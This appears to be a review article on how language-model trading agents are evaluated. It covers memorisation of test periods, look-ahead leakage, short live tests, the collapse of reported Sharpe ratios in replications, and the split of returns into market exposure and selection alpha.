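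In *Single-stage portfolio optimization with automated machine learning for M6*, Huang, Newton and colleagues choose portfolio weights directly from the data, so they don't have to convert forecasts into positions. Because such a model makes no separate forecast of returns, it can be scored on its trading results but not on forecast accuracy.

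## What have trading scores shown about language models that forecast markets?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have scored Sharpe ratios above 5 in short trading tests. Longer and stricter tests have produced much lower ratios, and most of the returns in those tests came from exposure to the market rather than from picking the right shares. Backtests are especially unreliable for these models because their training data may describe the test period. Live tests avoid that problem, but most have lasted only weeks or months, too short to separate skill from luck.

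### When the model has read about the test period

A trading agent is a program that sends a language model prices, news and a list of current holdings, then passes the model's orders to a broker or a simulator. The model's training data includes news reports and commentary on share prices written before its training cutoff. If a backtest covers 2022 and the cutoff is in 2025, the model may predict a crash correctly only because its training data described it.

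Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured how much OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna remembered by asking it, without giving it any data, how individual US shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69. For periods after its cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, and the 95% interval included zero. A real forecast with a correlation of 0.69 with 20-day returns would give an annual Sharpe ratio of about 2 when used to trade a single share.

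Profits often shrink when models are tested on periods after their training cutoff. Sury, in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, describes a paper called *Profit Mirage* in which the best agents lost at least half of their performance and many had results indistinguishable from zero. Such a drop doesn't prove that the models had memorised the earlier period, because market conditions also change between the two periods, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*.

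Backtest data can also leak future information, even if the model has memorized none of it. Many backtests match news to prices by date, so they pair a headline from 4:05 p.m. with a closing price from 4:00 p.m. Wang tested a simple rule that bought after good company news and sold short after bad news. It earned 32.0 basis points per trade with headlines matched by date and trades at the close, but lost 6.7 with headlines matched by publication time and trades at the next opening price.

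### Keeping the future out of the test

The simplest remedy is to test only on dates after the training cutoff, but this leaves little data for new models. *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026) uses ChatGPT-3.5, whose cutoff was September 2021, and tests it from October 2021 to April 2024. A Sharpe ratio from those 31 months has a standard error of about 0.6. For a model whose cutoff was six months ago, the standard error would be 1.4.

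Live trading guarantees that the outcomes aren't in the model's training data. However, nobody can repeat a live test, so a model released next year can't trade live on the days used for this year's ranking.

Another remedy is to hide the names and dates. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, replaced share codes with aliases and calendar dates with day numbers, then asked ten models to identify the disguised data. The most successful model named the right share on its first guess only 3.0% of the time. No model identified both the share (within five guesses) and the date (within seven trading days) more than 1.5% of the time. Telling a model not to use its memory doesn't work, according to earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite. But hiding names also removes legitimate knowledge, such as which companies are banks.

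Finally, researchers can train a model only on text from before the test period. This allows tests on older data if the dates on the training text are reliable, but it requires a separate model for each period.

### An audit of 91 papers

*Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, published by Henry Zhang in November 2026, audits how often researchers take these precautions. (This is a different Zhang from the one who linked R-squared to directional accuracy.) Zhang fixed the list of 91 papers, the questions and five hypotheses before examining any paper. Language models then answered the questions and had to support their answers with quotations, which a script checked against the papers. A second round on 18 papers matched the first at least 89% of the time on every question for which Zhang reports agreement.

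Of the 91 papers, 75 had a trading test. Among these, 51% deducted no trading costs, 40% deducted a flat rate, and 9% estimated costs from data. The median test lasted 12 months, so a typical Sharpe ratio from these tests has a standard error of about 1. Only 9% adjusted their results for the number of strategies tried, for example with the deflated Sharpe ratio.

Zhang also reports that 50 of the 51 papers whose tests might overlap the training data did not control for this. The 51 exclude papers known to have tested after the training cutoff, which makes the figure less informative than it looks. Across all 75 papers, 21 (28%) tested after the cutoff, traded live or used a model trained only on earlier text.

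Two of the hypotheses held. The median test was no longer than 12 months, and most papers with a possible overlap didn't control for it. The other three failed. Zhang had predicted that fewer than 10% of papers would report how many strategies they tried and fewer than 5% would adjust for it, but 40% reported a count or an adjusted result. Many of those counts were only repeated runs of the same strategy. Without them, the share was 23%, still higher than predicted.

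Zhang had also expected higher Sharpe ratios in shorter tests and in tests without costs. Neither pattern was statistically significant, but only 13 papers gave a usable ratio in their abstract or conclusion. The median ratio was 1.62 in the 11 papers that deducted costs and 3.46 in the two that didn't. With so few papers, especially without costs, these results are very little evidence of whether costs or test length matter.

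The papers came from one curated collection, so the percentages may not apply to the whole field. Zhang sells research tools in this area but has published the data so that others can check the counts. The audit shows that most published tests couldn't reveal a failing strategy, but it doesn't show that the strategies fail.

Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies in more detail and found examples of selection that may not show up in a count of trials. FinMem, an agent with a layered memory of past events, used the risk setting that earned the most during the test itself. FinCon, a team of agents, chose from shares with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods, a total nobody could have known when the test began.

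### TradingAgents, from 8.21 to 0.22

*TradingAgents* (2024) describes a system that imitates a trading firm. Four kinds of analyst agent study company accounts, news, public sentiment and price patterns. Two researcher agents then argue for and against buying, a trader agent proposes a trade, and a risk team and a fund manager adjust it. The published backtest covered January to March 2024, with results for three shares.

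| Share | Return from holding the share | TradingAgents return | TradingAgents Sharpe ratio | Worst drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −5.2% | 26.6% | 8.21 | 0.9% |
| Google | 7.8% | 24.4% | 6.39 | 1.7% |
| Amazon | 17.1% | 23.2% | 5.60 | 2.1% |

The figures are hard to reconcile. A gain of 26.6% in three months compounds to about 157% a year, but the paper gives Apple's annual return as 30.5%. The paper also doesn't mention trading costs.

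Chance alone does not easily explain the high ratios. The test covered 61 trading days, so Apple's ratio has a t-statistic of about 4.0 and Amazon's about 2.8. The highest ratio exceeded the range the developers had expected. They checked the agent's decisions for calculation errors and concluded that it had few setbacks in that period. They tested only three months because each prediction needed 11 calls to a language model and more than 20 to other tools.

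Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, attribute the results to a rally in all three shares, which can't be right for Apple because its shares fell. They do say the test avoided contamination from training data, but Xu and colleagues found no information about the models' cutoffs in the paper that reported the test.

The release notes for TauricResearch's *TradingAgents v0.4.0* list several fixes for look-ahead problems in earlier public versions of the software. In those versions, a backtest could use later revisions of economic data, or current social media posts instead of posts from the simulated date. The notes do not show that these faults affected the 2024 experiment.

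Later tests produced much lower scores. Xu and colleagues cite a one-year reproduction on five shares in which the portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. They add that the published results aren't detailed enough to recalculate the ratio or account for all the costs. One year is too short for a ratio of 0.22 to show that the system is useless, but a system with a true ratio near 5.60 would be very unlikely to score that low.

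*F²Agent* (2026) also tested TradingAgents, on five shares and bitcoin. TradingAgents' Sharpe ratios ranged from −0.09 for Apple to 1.59 for Microsoft and averaged 1.0, compared with 1.3 for buying and holding the same assets. The researchers were promoting a competing system, so they had little reason to get the best results from TradingAgents.

### A retest over two decades

FINSABER, a project by Li, Kim, Cucuringu and Ma, retested language-model strategies on more than 100 assets over two decades. According to Zhang's summary, most of the advantage reported in earlier papers disappeared.

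In one example from Nguyen and Pham, FinMem originally gained 23% on Microsoft shares, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.4, but lost 22% in the FINSABER retest, with a ratio of −1.24. The retest covered eight months instead of six and included trading costs, and we can't tell from the comparison how much each change contributed. Even so, it shows how fragile a result from one share and one short period can be.

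FINSABER also used lists of the companies that belonged to the index at the time, including ones that later failed. Testing only today's large companies gives every strategy an advantage. In Wang's data, equal investments in 56 of today's large US companies would have gained 40.1% in 2020, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 17.2%.

The language models' training data covered many of the years in these two decades. That should have helped them, if anything, so their poor results are more convincing.

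### Chinese shares without names or dates

Zhu and colleagues tested ten language models on the shares in the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies from January 2024 to April 2026. The models had access only to aliases, day numbers, prices, trading volumes and statistics calculated from them. They could look up any amount of this information before placing orders. The simulator filled the orders at the next day's opening price and charged 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales.

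The researchers then split each portfolio's return into three parts. The first was the return common to all the shares. The second came from nine styles, such as favouring volatile shares or recent winners. The remainder, called selection alpha, measures whether the model picked shares that did better than others with the same characteristics. The table shows six of the ten models and the index.

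| Model | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Market and style return | Selection alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | 1.13 | 71.0% | −0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 0.98 | 51.8% | −14.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0% | 1.15 | 58.0% | −4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 0.98 | 51.6% | 0.2% |
| CSI 300 index | 36.9% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | 0.29 | 61.9% | −38.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2% | −0.34 | 54.1% | −77.8% |

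(The last two columns don't add up to the total return, partly because they are averages over several runs, while the total is the median run.)

Five of the ten models beat the index, but only Claude Opus 4.7 had a selection alpha above zero, a negligible 0.2% over more than two years. GPT-5.5 ranked second by total return but sixth by selection alpha. A leaderboard based on profit would have ranked it highly mainly because it owned the kinds of shares that rose.

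Trading costs may explain part of the very negative alphas. The four models with the lowest alphas traded between 73 and 101 times their capital a year, compared with 14 to 44 times for the others. At the simulator's rates, a turnover of 100 times capital costs 10% of capital a year, or 20% if the figure is one-way turnover. If the researchers measured alpha after costs, a shortfall of this size over two years reflects excessive trading as much as poor choices.

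Zhu and colleagues also measured the effect of hiding the stocks' names, using the model Step-3.5-Flash in ten shorter periods. When it could see the names, it described Kweichow Moutai as a "liquor leader", although its data contained only prices and volumes. Without any price data, it still traded when given the names, losing 0.16%, but kept all its money in cash when given aliases.

But recognising the companies didn't improve the model's returns. With research tools, its median return was −2.11% with names and dates and −1.83% without them. For this model, memory changed the reasons it gave for trades much more than the profit. Hiding the names is still sensible, since other models may use their memories more effectively.

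### Market exposure and no alpha

Wang's benchmark tests agents on 56 large US companies in three periods: a rally in 2026, a decline in 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. An agent makes decisions after every fifth trading day and sees only headlines published before that day's close. It can hold up to ten shares and can't go short. To check for look-ahead errors, the software replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen date with random ones and replays each run. If anything the agent saw before that date changes, information from the future has leaked into the test.

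Wang analysed 91 runs of six small and mid-size models. Some runs used real names and others used aliases. The table shows the runs with aliases.

| | 2026 rally | 2022 decline | 2020 crash and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return, lowest to highest model | −0.6% to 8.1% | −8.4% to 1.4% | 0.9% to 25.4% |
| S&P 500 fund | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |
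| Average share of the account in stocks | 57% | 44% | 49% |

All six models beat the market on profit in 2022 and trailed it in 2026, mainly because they kept about half of their money in cash. They timed the 2020 crash poorly, with 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February and only 14% at its low in March.

A regression on the market and three styles (company size, growth and momentum) found no significant alpha in any of the 91 runs. This is weak evidence about any single run, because the standard error of its alpha was about 7.2% a year, so an agent would have needed an alpha of roughly 14% a year to reach significance. The average alpha over all the runs was estimated more precisely, at −2.3% a year with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which makes meaningful skill on average unlikely.

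Wang also compared 9,101 individual purchases and sales with a benchmark that substituted random shares from the same industry sector on the same day. A model without skill would rank at the 50th percentile of these random choices on average, and the agents ranked at the 54th. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, so good runs did not clearly outnumber bad ones.

Five models traded regularly, and they preferred shares with good news, but the benchmark's news score was almost uncorrelated with returns over the next five days (0.004). Taking the headlines away from two of the models changed their returns by an average of −0.3 percentage points, with an interval from −3.4 to 2.7.

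Language models add another source of luck, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Pairs of runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If six equally good models varied this much and each ran once, the best would beat the worst by about 12 points on average. The actual gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was 8.7 points, and some of the models' averages came from a single run. Xue found in a small execution experiment that delays and trading costs can also change how such models rank.

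### Probability scores and betting returns

Prophet Arena lets researchers compare accuracy with profit on the same forecasts. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) asked 23 versions of language models for probabilities on 1,367 events from Kalshi, a US prediction market. About three-quarters of the events were in sports. All the models received the same news and the current market prices.

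The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. To measure profit, they simulated a $1 bet on every contract. They bet on "yes" if the model's probability was above the market price and on "no" if it was below. If "yes" costs $0.40, a winning $1 bet on it pays $2.50.

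As with share forecasts, a forecast with a smaller error can still lose money, because the bet depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the market price. In the researchers' example, an event has a true probability of 60% and a market price of 50 cents. A forecast of 45% has a better (lower) expected Brier score than one of 90%, at 0.26 against 0.33, but it leads to a bet on "no" that loses 10 cents per contract on average. The forecast of 90% leads to a bet on "yes" that gains 10 cents per contract on average.

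The table shows four of the models, with ranks out of 24 entries in brackets. The market entry uses the market price as its forecast.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Average payout per $1 | Sharpe ratio per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (High) | 0.184 (1) | $0.943 (6) | −0.044 (11) |
| o3 | 0.188 (5) | $0.959 (5) | −0.013 (1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.193 (9) | $0.876 (17) | −0.023 (3) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 (10) | $0.982 (1) | −0.076 (14) |
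| Market price | 0.187 (3) | $0.899 (10) | −0.090 (18) |

Every forecaster lost money on average, so every Sharpe ratio is negative. o3 had the highest ratio, but someone who never placed a bet would have done better than all of them. The ranking isn't a guide to which model is best to bet with, because higher volatility moves a negative ratio closer to zero for the same average loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro came third despite losing over 12 cents per dollar, while Claude Opus 4.1 lost less than 2 cents and came 14th.

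The payouts and the ratios may also come from differently weighted bets. If both used the same weighting, the standard deviation of the payouts would be about $5.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.1. The $0.24 figure is implausibly low for bets that often lose the whole dollar.

The market's average payout of $0.899 isn't a fair measure of what ordinary traders earned. The market's forecast always equals the price, so it gives neither "yes" nor "no" an advantage, and the betting rule places every bet on the same side. The rule also makes models bet on every contract, even when their forecasts show no advantage. A fairer test would let them skip bets when their forecasts are close to the price.

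### Live trading and Alpha Arena

Alpha Arena, a contest run by the AI company Nof1, ranked models by the profit they made with real money. In its first season, which lasted about two and a half weeks in October and November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with a gain of about 22%. A DeepSeek model made a small profit, and the other four lost money.

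A season this short can't identify the best trader. Suppose each account had a volatility of 100% a year, which is plausible for cryptocurrency positions taken with borrowed money. Over 17 days, luck alone would produce gains and losses with a standard deviation of about 22%. The best of six independent models without skill would gain about 27% on average before costs, which is more than the actual winner gained. The large losses are better evidence of excessive risk than of bad forecasts, because a model can lose most of its money on a few oversized positions.

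When many agents are tested over a short period, the best Sharpe ratio can be high by chance. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports two months of live trading in a benchmark called Agent Market Arena, where one agent trading Tesla shares had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47. A ratio measured over two months has a standard error of about 2.5. According to Xu and colleagues, the benchmark combined four agent designs with five language models on four assets, which makes 80 combinations. If none of the 80 had any skill and their results were independent, the expected value of the highest ratio would be about 6.0.

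The developers observed that changing the agent's design affected results more than changing the language model. Nguyen and Pham treat this as their strongest evidence that how agents work together matters more than the choice of model, although they acknowledge the test covered few market conditions. With only two months of data, the differences between designs could also be due to luck.

The number of live accounts has grown much faster than the length of the tests. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts that traded cryptocurrency tokens with users' own money for 21 days in February and March 2026. If the accounts were independent and had no skill, the best would have an annualised Sharpe ratio of about 15 by luck. All used the same language model, so differences in profit would reflect users' instructions, settings and luck rather than the quality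 of the model.

Nguyen and Pham list a longer live result for QuantAgents, another team of agents, which traded shares in mainland China and Hong Kong from the third quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. Its Sharpe ratios were between 1.76 and 2.02, but over nine months even a ratio of 2.02 has a t-statistic of only about 1.7. The CSI 300 also rose 24% between early September and mid-November, so market exposure could explain much of the profit.

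### The best evidence of skill

The most promising evidence comes from forecasts that researchers recorded before the outcomes were known. In Prophet Arena, several leading models had better (lower) Brier scores than the market when an event was still far away. The market overtook them as the event approached because its prices responded to news faster. Over all the forecasts, GPT-5 (High) scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference smaller than the 0.006 margin of error on each score. The models had also seen the market price, so a model could match the market by copying it.

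For shares, Zhang singles out *Autonomous market intelligence*, in which Chen and Pu (2026) recorded a model's forecasts in advance and concluded that they predicted returns. Because the model could not have memorized the test period, the result is stronger evidence than a backtest with a higher Sharpe ratio. Other researchers would still need to repeat it over a different period.

In the Chinese benchmark, Qwen3.6-Plus beat the index by 48 percentage points after costs, even though the companies' identities were hidden from it. An investor would have welcomed that profit even though it came from style exposure. But much simpler models also made money in the same market. Zhu and colleagues trained 18 conventional forecasting models on earlier share prices, and one of them gained 87% with a Sharpe ratio of 2.02. The highest ratio for a language model was 1.15. With just over two years of data,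 that gap could be luck, but it gives no reason to prefer the language model.

Language models may be more useful for carrying out a strategy than for inventing one. Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash when the market looked uncertain or dangerous. In all six comparisons it held less in shares, by an average of 30 percentage points, and its worst drawdown shrank by an average of 9 points. These results show that the model followed the instruction, but they don't show that it could forecast returns.

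Neither Wang nor Zhu and colleagues tested the most capable models of late 2026, so their results don't rule out skill in newer systems. A newer model would have to show an advantage on dates after its training cutoff, and even a good one would probably need several years of trading to show it.
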